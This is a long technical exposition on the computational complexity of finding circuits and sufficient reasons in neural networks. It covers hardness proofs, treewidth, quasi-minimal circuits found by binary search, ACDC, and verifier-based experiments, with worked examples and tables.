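The same method can cover all Boolean inputs if the weights and biases are whole numbers and activations range from 0 to q − 1. The algorithm first finds which vectors of first-layer values the inputs can produce. It starts each first-layer neuron at the highest value any input gives it. For each input neuron in turn, it then tries both settings and subtracts the amount by which each setting lowers each first-layer neuron's value, stopping at zero. For d input neurons, this takes about 2d · q^w steps. The algorithm then treats each vector as one example, so the global query is also FPT with parameters w and q.

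### Unrestricted precision

If activations can be arbitrary numbers, q has no bound, and the algorithm may have to store a separate vector for every circuit. Other algorithms are unlikely to avoid this difficulty in general, because the local query is then NP-hard even at width 3. This too is a direct argument, not a published theorem.

The proof starts from the problem of choosing exactly k of n whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ so that they add up to a target T. This is a version of the NP-hard subset-sum problem, in which any number of choices is allowed. Adding n zeros to a subset-sum list of n numbers and requiring exactly n choices turns subset sum into the exact-k problem.

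Let M be larger than every number on the list. The network has one input neuron, whose outgoing weights are all 0, two output neurons, and one hidden layer for each number. Each hidden layer has three neurons:

1. A choice neuron with bias 1, which outputs 1 if the circuit keeps it.
2. A neuron for the first running total, to which the next layer adds aᵢ if the circuit keeps the choice neuron.
3. A neuron for the second running total, to which the next layer adds M − aᵢ in the same case.

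Both totals start at nM. The first output neuron outputs 1 if the first total reaches nM + T, and the second outputs 1 if the second total reaches nM + kM − T. Subtracting ½ from each threshold ensures that no sum is exactly zero. The budget is 2n + k + 3 neurons, enough for all the running totals, k choice neurons, the input and the two outputs.

For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 with k = 2 and T = 9, we can take M = 7, so the totals must rise by at least 9 and 5. Keeping all three choice neurons raises them by 14 and 7, so the full network outputs 1 twice. However, its twelve neurons exceed the budget of eleven.

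| Numbers chosen | Rise in the first total | Rise in the second total | Both outputs 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 6 | No |
| 3 and 6 | 9 | 5 | Yes |
| 5 and 6 | 11 | 3 | No |

We can assume T < kM, since otherwise no k numbers reach the target. A sufficient circuit must keep every running-total neuron, because removing one would lose the starting value nM, and the n numbers together cannot make up for it. A circuit within the budget therefore keeps some number j ≤ k of choice neurons. If their numbers add up to S, the two outputs require S ≥ T and jM − S ≥ kM − T. Adding these inequalities gives jM ≥ kM, so j = k. The second inequality then gives S ≤ T, so S = T. Conversely, any k numbers that add up to T give a sufficient circuit.

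The proof relies at two points on the full network outputting 1. The network outputs 1 whenever a valid choice exists, because adding more numbers only raises the totals. The translation can first check whether the full network outputs 1 and, if it does not, return a fixed network that has no circuit within its budget.

The sufficient-circuit query is therefore para-NP-hard in width, and very probably not in XP. The network in the proof ignores its input, so the proof also covers the global query. Of the fourteen quantities in the parameter table, only the total number of neurons makes the sufficient-circuit query FPT by itself, assuming FPT ≠ W[1].

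This hardness depends on large numbers. With 40 numbers of at most 100 each, the layer-by-layer search is fast because there are only 41 · 4,001 = 164,041 possible combinations of how many numbers a circuit has chosen and their sum. With 40 numbers of 40 digits each, all 2⁴⁰ choices can have different sums.

Activations can become very large even when the weights are limited. If each layer has two neurons and both add up the whole previous layer with weights of 1, the values double at every layer and can exceed 10¹⁵ after 50 layers. The relevant parameter is therefore the number of values a neuron can take. A similar parameter appears in training, the problem of choosing weights that fit a set of examples. *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (Doron-Arad, 2024) gives an algorithm for training networks with one hidden layer and one output when the weights come from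 a fixed list. Its running time is a polynomial times M^O(m), where M is here the largest number the network can compute and m is the number of examples. As in the layer-by-layer search, the number of examples multiplies the exponent.

### Packing many bits into one neuron

Published proofs about narrow networks also rely on precision. They concern verification, which means deciding whether any input gives a network a specified output. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification is NP-complete at width 4 for networks with a single input between 0 and 1. At width 1 it takes polynomial time, because the network computes a monotone function with at most 2L + 2 linear pieces for L hidden layers. Widths 2 and 3 remain open.

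The proof stores a truth assignment in one number, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment "true, false" becomes ¼ + 3/16 = 7/16. Numbers that begin with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those that begin with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. A ReLU network needs the gap between these ranges because it computes a continuous function, which cannot jump from 1 to 3. To read a digit, the network uses a function that equals 1 up to ½, rises to 3 at ¾ and then stays there. Multiplying the number by 4 and subtracting the digit brings the next digit to the front. For 7/16, this gives 7/4 − 1 = ¾, which begins with 3.

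The network checks the clauses one after another and rotates the digits back into place each time, so it needs no separate neuron for each variable. Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid encodings, and the fourth neuron carries an error value that detects them. The final value N(x) is 0 for some input x if the formula is satisfiable, and at least ½ for every input otherwise.

Suppose we add a neuron that computes max(0, ¼ − N(x)) and connect it with weight 1 to an output neuron with bias −⅛. The network then outputs 1 on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable, while the circuit containing only the input and output neurons always outputs 0. Checking whether this circuit matches the network on all inputs between 0 and 1 is therefore coNP-hard at width 4.

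Each digit the network reads multiplies any rounding error by 4. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) notes that simulating k such steps therefore needs a precision of about 4⁻ᵏ. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for 26 base-4 digits. At this precision, the encoding can only produce formulas with up to 26 variables, which a computer can solve by trying every assignment (at most 67 million).

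Verification remains hard even when some error is allowed in the final output. The same paper proves that verification with a fixed tolerance is NP-complete at width 6 for smooth activation functions such as tanh. The numbers inside the network still need high precision.

### Treewidth

The layer-by-layer search has to consider all the neurons in a layer together. If the wiring is sparse, an algorithm may be able to treat parts of a wide layer separately. Treewidth measures how far this is possible.

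A graph's treewidth is defined by arranging overlapping groups of its vertices, called bags, in a tree. The two ends of every edge must appear together in at least one bag, and the bags containing any given vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest bag minus one, for the arrangement that makes this number smallest. A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1. For a neural network, the vertices are neurons and the edges are connections with nonzero weight.

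In a dense network, treewidth is no smaller than width. Two adjacent layers of w neurons each, with every possible connection between them, already have treewidth w. A tree decomposition achieves this value if each bag contains one whole layer and a single neuron from the other. No decomposition does better, because every graph of treewidth t has a vertex with at most t neighbours, and here every neuron has w neighbours.

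In a sparsely wired network, an algorithm can move through the tree of bags instead of the layers. This extension also rests on a direct argument. For each neuron in the current bag, the algorithm records whether the circuit keeps the neuron, what value it is assumed to output, and how much of its incoming sum has been counted so far. By the time the algorithm moves to a bag without that neuron, it has counted all the neuron's connections, so it can check the assumed value against the sum and discard any record where the two are inconsistent. Where two branches of the tree meet, the algorithm combines records with the same assumptions and adds their partial sums.

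If a neuron's value can take q values and its partial sum s values, there are at most 1 + qs possibilities for each neuron in a bag. The local query is therefore FPT for treewidth, q and s together. For example, if all activations are 0 or 1, all weights are −1 or 1, and each neuron has at most four incoming connections, a partial sum has at most five possible values, which gives at most 11 possibilities per neuron. With treewidth 3, a bag has at most four neurons and 11⁴ = 14,641 records, even if each layer has thousands of neurons.

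A network with few connections can still have high treewidth. In the clique network for a graph with 1,000 vertices and 20,000 edges, only about 61,000 of the 20 million possible connections between adjacent layers have nonzero weight, or 0.3 per cent. Each edge neuron takes input from only two vertex neurons. The circuit query is still W[1]-hard on these networks, because their hidden layers reproduce the graph with an extra neuron on each edge. The network's treewidth is therefore at least that of the graph, which is at least k − 1 if the graph contains a clique of k vertices.

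Restricting a network's structure can also make training tractable. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2023), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, show that ReLU networks of constant size can be trained optimally in polynomial time if each hidden neuron has at most one outgoing connection. For networks without ReLU, they use a structure called an untangling, which splits part of the network into connected blocks, one for each input and output. Given an untangling, their algorithm trains the network in polynomial time, and they can find an untangling in linear time if the treewidth is constant. Froese and Hertrich (2024), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, prove that training is NP-hard with only two input neurons and one hidden layer, but FPT in the number of input and hidden neurons together if the network must fit the data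 exactly and compute a convex function. These results do not carry over to circuit discovery, where the weights are already fixed.

### Weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models whose wiring is sparse because most of their weights were forced to zero during training. The researchers pruned these models, and dense models with a similar training loss, until only a small circuit for each task remained. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact severely reduced performance, so the model had no equally good alternative to the circuit.

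A 16-fold reduction could bring some circuits within reach of exhaustive search. It would shrink a circuit of 64 neurons to four, about the largest that a search through 10,000 neurons can handle. However, pruning is not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit, so the factor of 16 compares the circuits it found in the two kinds of model, which may not be the smallest possible.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in a weight-sparse model trained on code, a matched sparse and dense pair trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had individual explanations, which was not true of the dense models. This makes a circuit easier to describe once found, but it does not bound the time needed to find it.

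Neither circuit size nor the share of zero weights determines a model's treewidth. A transformer's layers all read from and write to the residual stream, a shared set of values that can connect neurons with no direct link. Attention adds connections between positions in the text, so the graph for a single prompt contains a copy of each neuron for every position. To use the treewidth algorithm, a researcher would have to estimate the treewidth of this larger graph and extend the algorithm to handle attention's multiplications.

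In the 2025 experiments, sparser weights also led to sparser activations in the residual stream. Sparse activations could help the layer-by-layer search, because a circuit for one input never needs to keep a neuron that outputs 0. A layer of 1,000 neurons with activations of 0 or 1 has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible activation vectors, but only about 167 million if at most three neurons can be active at once. This limit would have to hold in every circuit the search considers. Measurements on the intact model are not enough to establish it, because removing one neuron can switch on others that it was suppressing.

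## Queries solvable in polynomial time: one guaranteed breaking point instead of a smallest circuit

The restrictions discussed so far limit the network, the inputs or the region to search. A researcher can instead ask for less than a smallest circuit. Even a circuit close to the smallest in size is hard to find. Adolfi and colleagues propose searching for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, together with one neuron whose removal would stop the circuit from doing so. An algorithm can find both in polynomial time.

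### Why approximation does not help

As noted earlier, the smallest sufficient circuit has no polynomial-time approximation scheme unless P = NP. Under the same condition, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit with at most c extra neurons, for any fixed number c. A single three-layer vertex-cover network can be built for c + 1 separate copies of a graph. If a circuit in this network has at most c neurons more than the smallest, at least one copy contains no extra neuron, and that copy's hidden neurons give a smallest vertex cover.

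The published proof does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that always comes within a constant factor, such as two, of the smallest size. A direct argument, not a published theorem, rules this out unless P = NP. It uses hitting set, which has no polynomial-time approximation within any constant factor under the same assumption. For m sets, the argument uses a four-layer network with one input neuron and one output neuron for each set. Each element has an AND neuron in the third layer and m supporting neurons in the second, and the AND neuron outputs 1 only if all m are present. An output neuron outputs 1 if the AND neuron of any element in its set does.

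On input 1, every output of the whole network is 1. A sufficient circuit must therefore keep all m + 1 neurons for every element of some hitting set. If the smallest hitting set has h elements, the smallest circuit has (h + 1)(m + 1) neurons, including the input and outputs. A circuit at most c times as large gives a hitting set of at most c(h + 1) elements, which is at most 2c times h.

Minimum ablation, clamping and patching sets cannot be approximated within any constant factor in polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues prove this by a reduction from dominating set, assuming FPT ≠ W[1], but P ≠ NP would be enough, because dominating set is as hard to approximate as hitting set.

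Randomness is unlikely to help either. A fast randomised algorithm that found a smallest circuit with high probability in every network would give us a similar algorithm for every problem in NP, which complexity theorists also consider very unlikely.

### A binary search for a breaking point

A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one identified neuron, the breaking point, whose removal makes the circuit fail. The circuit can be any size, and some of its other neurons may be superfluous. For a given list of inputs, Adolfi and colleagues find one with a binary search:

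1. Put the n removable neurons in any order, and let Nᵢ be the network without the first i of them.
2. Start with N₀, the whole network, which works, and Nₙ, which has none of these neurons and must fail.
3. Test the network halfway between the current working network and the current failing one. It replaces whichever of the two gave the same result.
4. Repeat until the two networks differ by a single neuron. Return the working network as the circuit and that neuron as the breaking point.

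Suppose eight hidden neurons all output 1 on the given input. Their weights into the output neuron, in order of removal, are +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1 and +1, and the output neuron has bias −½. The whole network outputs 1.

| Network | Neurons left | Sum of their weights | Output | Works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₀ | 1 to 8 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| N₁ | 2 to 8 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| N₂ | 3 to 8 | 0 | 0 | No |
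| N₃ | 4 to 8 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| N₄ | 5 to 8 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| N₅ | 6 to 8 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| N₆ | 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 | No |
| N₇ | 8 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| N₈ | None | 0 | 0 | No |

The search tests N₄, which works, then N₆, which fails, then N₅, which works. N₅ and N₆ differ only in neuron 6, so the search returns the circuit of neurons 6, 7 and 8 with neuron 6 as its breaking point.

The search succeeds even though the output switches back and forth as neurons are removed. Whenever one network works and a later one fails, somewhere from the first to the second a working network comes directly before a failing one. This example has three such places, and the search finds one of them in about log₂ n tests, which is 14 for 10,000 neurons and 20 for a million.

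Step 2 depends on Nₙ failing. Adolfi and colleagues consider this guaranteed because all the neurons are gone. But the input and output neurons stay in every circuit, and the output neuron's bias alone may produce the right answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* explicitly states the condition that Nₙ fails in its version of the algorithm.

Without the condition, the query is NP-hard. A direct reduction from maximum cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with at least K edges between them, shows this. The network has one hidden neuron per vertex, and each of these neurons outputs 1. For each edge, two neurons in the next layer compute the difference between the outputs of its two vertex neurons, one in each direction. If a circuit keeps exactly one of the edge's vertex neurons, one of the two difference neurons outputs 1. Otherwise, both output 0. The output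 neuron outputs 1 if at least K difference neurons output 1.

The whole network and the bare circuit both output 0. Removing the breaking point of a quasi-minimal circuit would have to change the output to 1, so the kept and removed vertices would then form a cut with at least K edges. Conversely, if such a cut exists, removing neurons one at a time to reach it must pass a breaking point. In practice, running the bare circuit once shows whether the condition holds. If it does not, the bare circuit is the smallest sufficient circuit, and no further search for a small circuit is needed.

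Even when the condition holds, a quasi-minimal circuit need not be small. In the example, neuron 7 is superfluous, and neuron 8 alone would have been sufficient. Neuron 8 is also a second breaking point of the returned circuit, but the search doesn't identify it.

The circuit's size can depend heavily on the order of the neurons. Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden neurons and just one of them produces the output. The search returns the whole network if that neuron comes first, and a circuit with only that hidden neuron if it comes last. Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing the order with a heuristic, for example one based on gradients, which estimate how strongly each neuron affects the output.

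The circuit also has no guarantee for inputs outside the list. To cover all Boolean inputs, each test would have to solve a coNP-complete problem. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether the global query has a polynomial-time algorithm. With d input neurons, a test can try all 2ᵈ inputs, so the global query is FPT with respect to d whenever Nₙ fails on some input. For d = 20 and 10,000 neurons, the search needs about 15 million runs of candidate circuits.

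### Patching and concept neurons

The same search can find a set of neurons for which patching in the values from an input y produces the output on y for every input x on a list. The set must contain a breaking point, which is a neuron that changes the output for at least one x when returned to its normal value. The search starts with no patched neurons and adds them in a fixed order. Patching every hidden neuron always produces the output on y, so the search can begin whenever some x has a different output from y.

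Finding the fewest neurons to patch is W[2]-hard, but in an MLP it is easy to find a set of neurons to patch within a single layer. Patching a whole hidden layer is enough, because earlier layers affect later ones only through it. A researcher can therefore search each layer separately. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten tests, each covering every x on the list.

Finding neurons that respond to a concept is another query solvable in polynomial time. Neuroscientists know the idea as the grandmother neuron, a cell that would respond only to one's grandmother. Adolfi and colleagues call these gnostic neurons. Given two lists of inputs, a threshold t and a number k, the task is to find at least k neurons whose activation is at least t on every input in the first list and below t on every input in the second.

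An algorithm can run the network once on each input, record every activation and keep the neurons that pass. With 1,000 pictures of dogs and 1,000 other pictures, 2,000 runs are enough to test every neuron. This is easy because each neuron passes or fails independently of the others, so the algorithm doesn't have to search combinations of neurons.

A neuron can pass the test without affecting the output. In the five-neuron network described earlier, A and B output 1 for x = 1 and 0 for x = 0, so both pass with t = ½, but removing either one leaves the output unchanged. The query can also require that silencing a neuron changes the behaviour, and it remains tractable because this adds only one run per neuron and input.

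### Greedy removal and ACDC

Many circuit-discovery methods go through a network's components in some order and remove each one if the network still shows the behaviour without it. A well-known example, ACDC (Conmy and colleagues, 2023), removes a component if doing so has a small enough effect on the behaviour. Chen and colleagues applied ACDC to the connections of GPT-2 Small and compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections on three language tasks.

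A single pass over n components takes n tests, compared with about log₂ n for the binary search. The result still depends on the order of testing. If either of two connections is enough, the search can remove whichever it tests first and must then keep the other. Chen and colleagues measured this variation by extracting 30 circuits with different random seeds and counting the connections that differed between each pair.

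They also modified ACDC to apply both the disruption and restoration tests to every connection. For circuits of 5,000 connections on a task about identifying a person in a sentence, pairs of circuits from standard ACDC differed on an average of 127 more connections than pairs from the modified version.

ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard queries in general, but it can produce circuits with some of the properties researchers want. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this explains why its circuits can be unfaithful on new inputs, contain superfluous parts and vary between analyses.

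However, a single greedy pass may return a circuit with no breaking point. Suppose neurons a, b and z all output 1, with weights +1, +1 and −1 into an output neuron with bias −½. The network outputs 1. The search first tries removing a, but keeps it because the remaining weights sum to 0 and the output changes. It keeps b for the same reason, then removes z, which raises the sum to 2. The final circuit contains a and b, and removing either one alone no longer changes the output.

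*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore proves only that a single pass reaches a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, provided the bare circuit fails. The first time the search keeps a component, the current circuit and that component together answer the query. In the example, the circuit is the whole network and its breaking point is a. ACDC can answer the quasi-minimal query if it records this pair, but the circuit it returns may not be quasi-minimal.

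Repeating the pass until no component can be removed fixes this problem. In the example, a second pass removes component a and leaves only b. The repeated search takes at most about n²/2 tests, and every component left at the end is a breaking point.

But such a circuit may still contain groups of components it doesn't need. In an example from the same paper, an input x between 0 and 1 feeds three hidden units, v₁, v₂ and v₃, which all copy it. The output is v₁ − v₂ + v₃ = x. Removing v₁ or v₃ gives 0 and removing v₂ gives 2x, so no single removal preserves the output. Removing v₁ and v₂ together preserves it, because they cancel. Adding more cancelling pairs can make the circuit arbitrarily larger than the smallest one. With 50 pairs, the greedy search keeps all 101 hidden units, although one would be enough.

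### When greedy search finds a minimal circuit

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes four grades of minimality and illustrates them with a network that outputs the exclusive or of six components, so it outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. For inputs x₁ and x₂, component v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ each compute the exclusive or of x₁ and x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

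| Grade | Requirement | Example | Tests needed for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one single removal breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₆ | About log₂ n |
| Locally minimal | Every single removal breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Up to about n²/2 |
| Minimal | No smaller part of the circuit works | v₂, v₄ | n, if adding components never breaks a circuit |
| Minimum | No smaller circuit in the network works | v₁ | Exponentially many in the worst case for known methods |

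A single greedy pass is enough to find a minimal circuit if monotonicity holds, meaning that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Suppose the search keeps a component v because the current circuit fails without it. The final circuit lies inside the current one, so if some part of the final circuit worked without v, we could add components to that part until we had the current circuit without v. By monotonicity, that circuit would work too. But that circuit failed, so no part of the final circuit works without v.

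Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a minimal circuit in an arbitrary network, but a direct argument shows that it is NP-hard. The argument uses the earlier three-layer network, in which neuron z is necessary exactly when a logical formula is unsatisfiable, and adds an output neuron for each literal neuron that computes the literal minus z plus ½. A sufficient circuit that keeps z must then keep every literal neuron, so it is the whole network. A sufficient circuit without z must contain literals that satisfy the formula without contradicting one another. The whole network is therefore minimal exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so an algorithm that always found a minimal circuit would decide satisfiability.

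*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives conditions that ensure monotonicity. For every input in a region Z, the circuit's output must stay close to the network's, no matter which single input from a region Z′ sets the values of the removed components. Z′ must contain Z. In addition, if one input gives some components certain values and another input gives other components theirs, a single input in Z′ must produce all those values together.

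The cancelling units show why mixing values from different inputs matters. A circuit containing only v₃ passes, because v₁ and v₂ take their values from the same input and cancel. Adding v₁ breaks the circuit, because v₁ then takes its value from the current input while v₂ takes its value from another, and the two no longer cancel. Trained networks with near-duplicate components could fail the condition in the same way.

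The earlier lower bound from blocking sets also depends on monotonicity. The bound is exact once all the blocking sets are known, because a smallest set of components that includes at least one from every blocking set is a minimum circuit. Likewise, a smallest set that includes at least one component from every working circuit is a minimum blocking set.

The paper's slowest algorithm uses this link between blocking sets and circuits. It tests all single components for blocking, then all pairs, then all triples, and skips any set that contains a known blocking set. After each stage, a solver finds a smallest selection that includes a component from every blocking set found so far. If that selection works as a circuit, it is a minimum circuit and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, its size is a lower bound on the size of a minimum circuit, and the algorithm moves on to larger sets. If the criterion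 isn't monotone, neither the minimality nor the lower bound is guaranteed.

### Experiments with a verifier

These algorithms bound the number of tests, but a single test may be slow. Checking a circuit over a continuous region is itself a hard problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the verifier α,β-CROWN for this check. The method combines the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, and the verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance.

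The experiments covered four small vision networks. The network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has hidden layers of 13 and 11 neurons and ten outputs, which makes 34 units. The other three networks are for CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images for steering an aircraft). Their units are convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image.

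Each search made a single greedy pass to find a circuit that worked on three images, setting removed units to zero. One version tested circuits only on the images themselves, while the other used the verifier to check every image within a small distance of them.

| Dataset | Units in the network | Average circuit size, images only | Average circuit size, verified | Images-only circuits that held over the whole region | Average time, verified |
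|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Every verified circuit held over the whole region because the search accepted a removal only after a successful proof. Searches that tested only the images took less than a third of a second on average. The percentages leave out circuits that the verifier could not decide within the time limit, which were at most 5 per cent in these experiments.

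The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but this depended on the size of the region. On MNIST, increasing the permitted change to each pixel from 0.005 to 0.05 raised the average size of a verified circuit from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. The share of images-only circuits that held fell from 46 per cent to zero. At the larger setting, the verified circuits contained an average of 16 neurons that their images-only counterparts lacked, and lacked an average of only 0.13 that those counterparts contained. The quick search had mostly missed neurons that the larger region required, rather than finding an alternative mechanism.

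The experiments on replacement values described earlier also included setting the removed units to their averages over 100 training images. This was no more reliable than setting them to zero, and only 33 to 63 per cent of the resulting circuits passed the verifier's check, depending on the dataset. The results exclude the 31 per cent of CIFAR-10 cases in which the verifier timed out.

In this MNIST test, the verified circuits averaged 17 neurons, compared with 20 for zero-ablation. Their smaller size does not necessarily make them better explanations. The replacement values came from images very close to the original, so the removed neurons still carried much of their normal signal. If the region shrank to the original image alone, every removed neuron would keep its normal value and even an empty circuit would pass.

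The last experiment compared the search algorithms on 50 single MNIST images. Each circuit had to withstand changes to both the image and the removed units. The binary search finished first but returned larger circuits than the greedy pass. The hitting-set method was the slowest. In a network of 34 neurons, it has 6,579 sets of one, two or three neurons to test, while a greedy pass needs 34 tests and a binary search about six. The tests ran on 14 parallel workers, with up to 30 seconds allowed for each test. In some runs, the hitting-set solver's selection passed the verifier's check, which makes it a minimum circuit if the criterion is monotone for that network.

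## Explanations in terms of input features

The queries so far select neurons inside the network, but a related query leaves the network whole and selects input features. A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values fix the output, whatever values the other features take. Given a network, a Boolean input and a number k, the task is to find a sufficient reason with at most k features. Adolfi and colleagues classify this query for every combination of the parameters they consider.

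Suppose a network outputs 1 when feature A is 1 and at least one of B and C is 1. On the input where all three are 1, {A, B} is a sufficient reason, because the output stays at 1 whatever C is. {A, C} is also a sufficient reason, but {B, C} is not, because setting A to 0 changes the output.

A sufficient reason stays sufficient when a feature is added, because fixing more features leaves fewer possible inputs. A single greedy pass over the features therefore always finds a minimal sufficient reason, although each sufficiency test may be slow. A sufficient circuit, by contrast, can stop being sufficient when a component is added.

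### Perceptrons, trees and networks

Barceló and colleagues used queries like this one to compare types of model in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They call one type more interpretable than another for a given query if the query is easier to answer for that type. They also studied the minimum change required, the smallest number of features that must be flipped to change the output. In the example above, this number is one, because flipping A is enough.

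| Model | Check a proposed sufficient reason | Find one with at most k features | Change the output with at most k flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (no hidden layer) | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Decision tree | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| MLP | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

A smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a perceptron because each feature contributes separately to one sum. With weights 4, 3, −2 and 1, a bias of −3 and the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the sum is 5, so the output is 1. If every feature is free, the lowest possible sum is −2 − 3 = −5. Fixing the first feature raises this minimum by 4, to −1, and fixing the second raises it by 3, to 2, so the output stays 1 whatever the other two are. These two features are a smallest sufficient reason, and an algorithm can find them by sorting the features by how much fixing each one raises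 the minimum.

### What "deeper is harder" means

The hardness proofs for MLPs need only a few layers, so NP and Σ₂ᵖ do not separate shallow networks from deep ones. To distinguish them, Barceló and colleagues parameterized the minimum-change query by k and used the W(Maj) hierarchy, a relative of the W classes. Its levels correspond to logical circuits of increasing depth built only from majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

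They proved that for networks with 3t + 3 layers, not counting the input layer, the query is hard for level t of this hierarchy and belongs to level 3t + 7. The query on six-layer networks (t = 1) therefore belongs to level 10, while the query on 36-layer networks (t = 11) is hard for level 11. If level 11 contains harder problems than level 10, the query is harder for 36 layers than for six. The same argument applies to 3t + 3 and 9t + 27 layers for any t.

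This result is narrower than the slogan. It assumes that the levels of the hierarchy are all different, which nobody has proved, and it covers only networks whose weights and biases have at most about as many digits as the logarithm of the number of neurons. It does not show that seven-layer networks are harder to explain than six-layer ones. It also concerns flips that change the output, so it does not show how the difficulty of finding sufficient reasons depends on depth.

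### One hidden layer is enough

Adolfi and colleagues showed that finding a small sufficient reason is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. They used the vertex neurons of the clique network as its inputs, all set to 1. In the earlier graph with edges 12, 13, 23 and 34, the output is 1 when at least three edge neurons are active. Holding vertices 1, 2 and 3 at 1 guarantees three active edges, whatever the value of vertex 4. Holding 1, 3 and 4 at 1 guarantees only two, so setting vertex 2 to 0 can change the output. A sufficient reason of size k must therefore be a clique.

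The network has one output neuron and no weight above 1, and its largest bias depends only on k. The query is therefore W[1]-hard for depth, number of outputs, largest weight, largest bias and k together.

If all inputs to the same network start at 0, flipping k of them to 1 changes the output exactly when those k inputs form a clique. The minimum-change query is therefore W[1]-hard in k even with a single hidden layer, so the depth result shows that extra layers make an already intractable problem harder.

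Limiting sufficient reasons to a small size k helps even less than W[1]-hardness implies. In the clique network, a proposed reason is easy to check because the worst case sets every other feature to 0, so trying all sets of k features takes about nᵏ checks. In other networks, checking is itself hard, even for the empty set. The earlier robustness example included a network with one hidden layer that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy a logical formula. For an input that violates the formula, the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The query is therefore coNP-hard at k = 0, and it is not in XP with respect to k unless P = NP.

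Finding a sufficient reason close to the smallest size is also hard in general. Adolfi and colleagues adapted their patching network, which encodes the dominating set problem, to show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sufficient reason within a constant factor of the smallest size unless FPT = W[1].

### Why width is enough for features but not for circuits

The query becomes tractable when the network has few input neurons. With d Boolean features, an algorithm can proceed as follows:

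1. Run the network on all 2ᵈ inputs and mark every set of features whose joint flipping changes the output.
2. Mark every set that contains a marked set.
3. Return the smallest set of features whose complement is unmarked.

This works because a set is a sufficient reason exactly when no combination of flips among the other features changes the output. The marking takes about d · 2ᵈ steps. For d = 20, the algorithm needs about a million runs of the network and 21 million marking steps. Adolfi and colleagues use a looser bound, dᵈ · 2ᵈ, which is about 10³² for d = 20. Their bound is still enough to prove that the query is FPT in d.

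The input layer is no wider than the widest layer, so d is at most the width. The query is therefore FPT in width alone, at any depth, and also in the total number of neurons. Of the 255 non-empty combinations of the eight parameters, the 224 that include the number of inputs, the width or the total number of neurons are FPT. The other 31 are W[1]-hard.

The same step fails for circuits because a circuit query involves choosing neurons in every layer. A network of width 4 has at most 16 Boolean input vectors, but each extra hidden layer of four neurons multiplies the number of circuits by 16. The layer-by-layer search avoids this growth only when neurons take few values. With unrestricted precision, the circuit query is NP-hard at width 3.

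The positive result for features depends on counting the input layer as part of the width. Narrow hidden layers alone are not enough if the weights can be large, as a direct argument, not a published theorem, shows. The subset-sum problem asks whether some of n positive whole numbers add up to a target T > 0. A network can encode this problem with one input for each number and two hidden neurons, which compute how far the chosen sum lies above and below T. The output neuron subtracts both values from ½, so the network outputs 1 only if the sum is exactly T. On the all-zeros input the network outputs 0, and the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when no choice of numbers adds up to T. The query is therefore coNP-hard even with one hidden layer of two neurons.

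### Trees, rules and decision diagrams

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models that people can read directly are easier to explain. It covers decision trees, lists of if-then rules, and ensembles that decide by majority vote. The 2024 conference version also covers ordered decision diagrams, which test one feature at a time, as trees do, but in a fixed order and with branches that can merge. The width of a diagram is the largest number of nodes at one level.

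The table gives results for three kinds of model in which explanation size and model structure interact. Explanation size is the number of fixed features for a sufficient reason and the number of flipped features for a smallest change.

| Model | Query | Parameters | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | Smallest sufficient reason | Explanation size | W[2]-hard, in XP |
| One decision list | Smallest change | Explanation size | W[2]-hard, in XP |
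| One decision list | Smallest change | Explanation size and rule length | FPT |
| One decision list | Smallest sufficient reason | Explanation size and rule length, both constant | coNP-hard |
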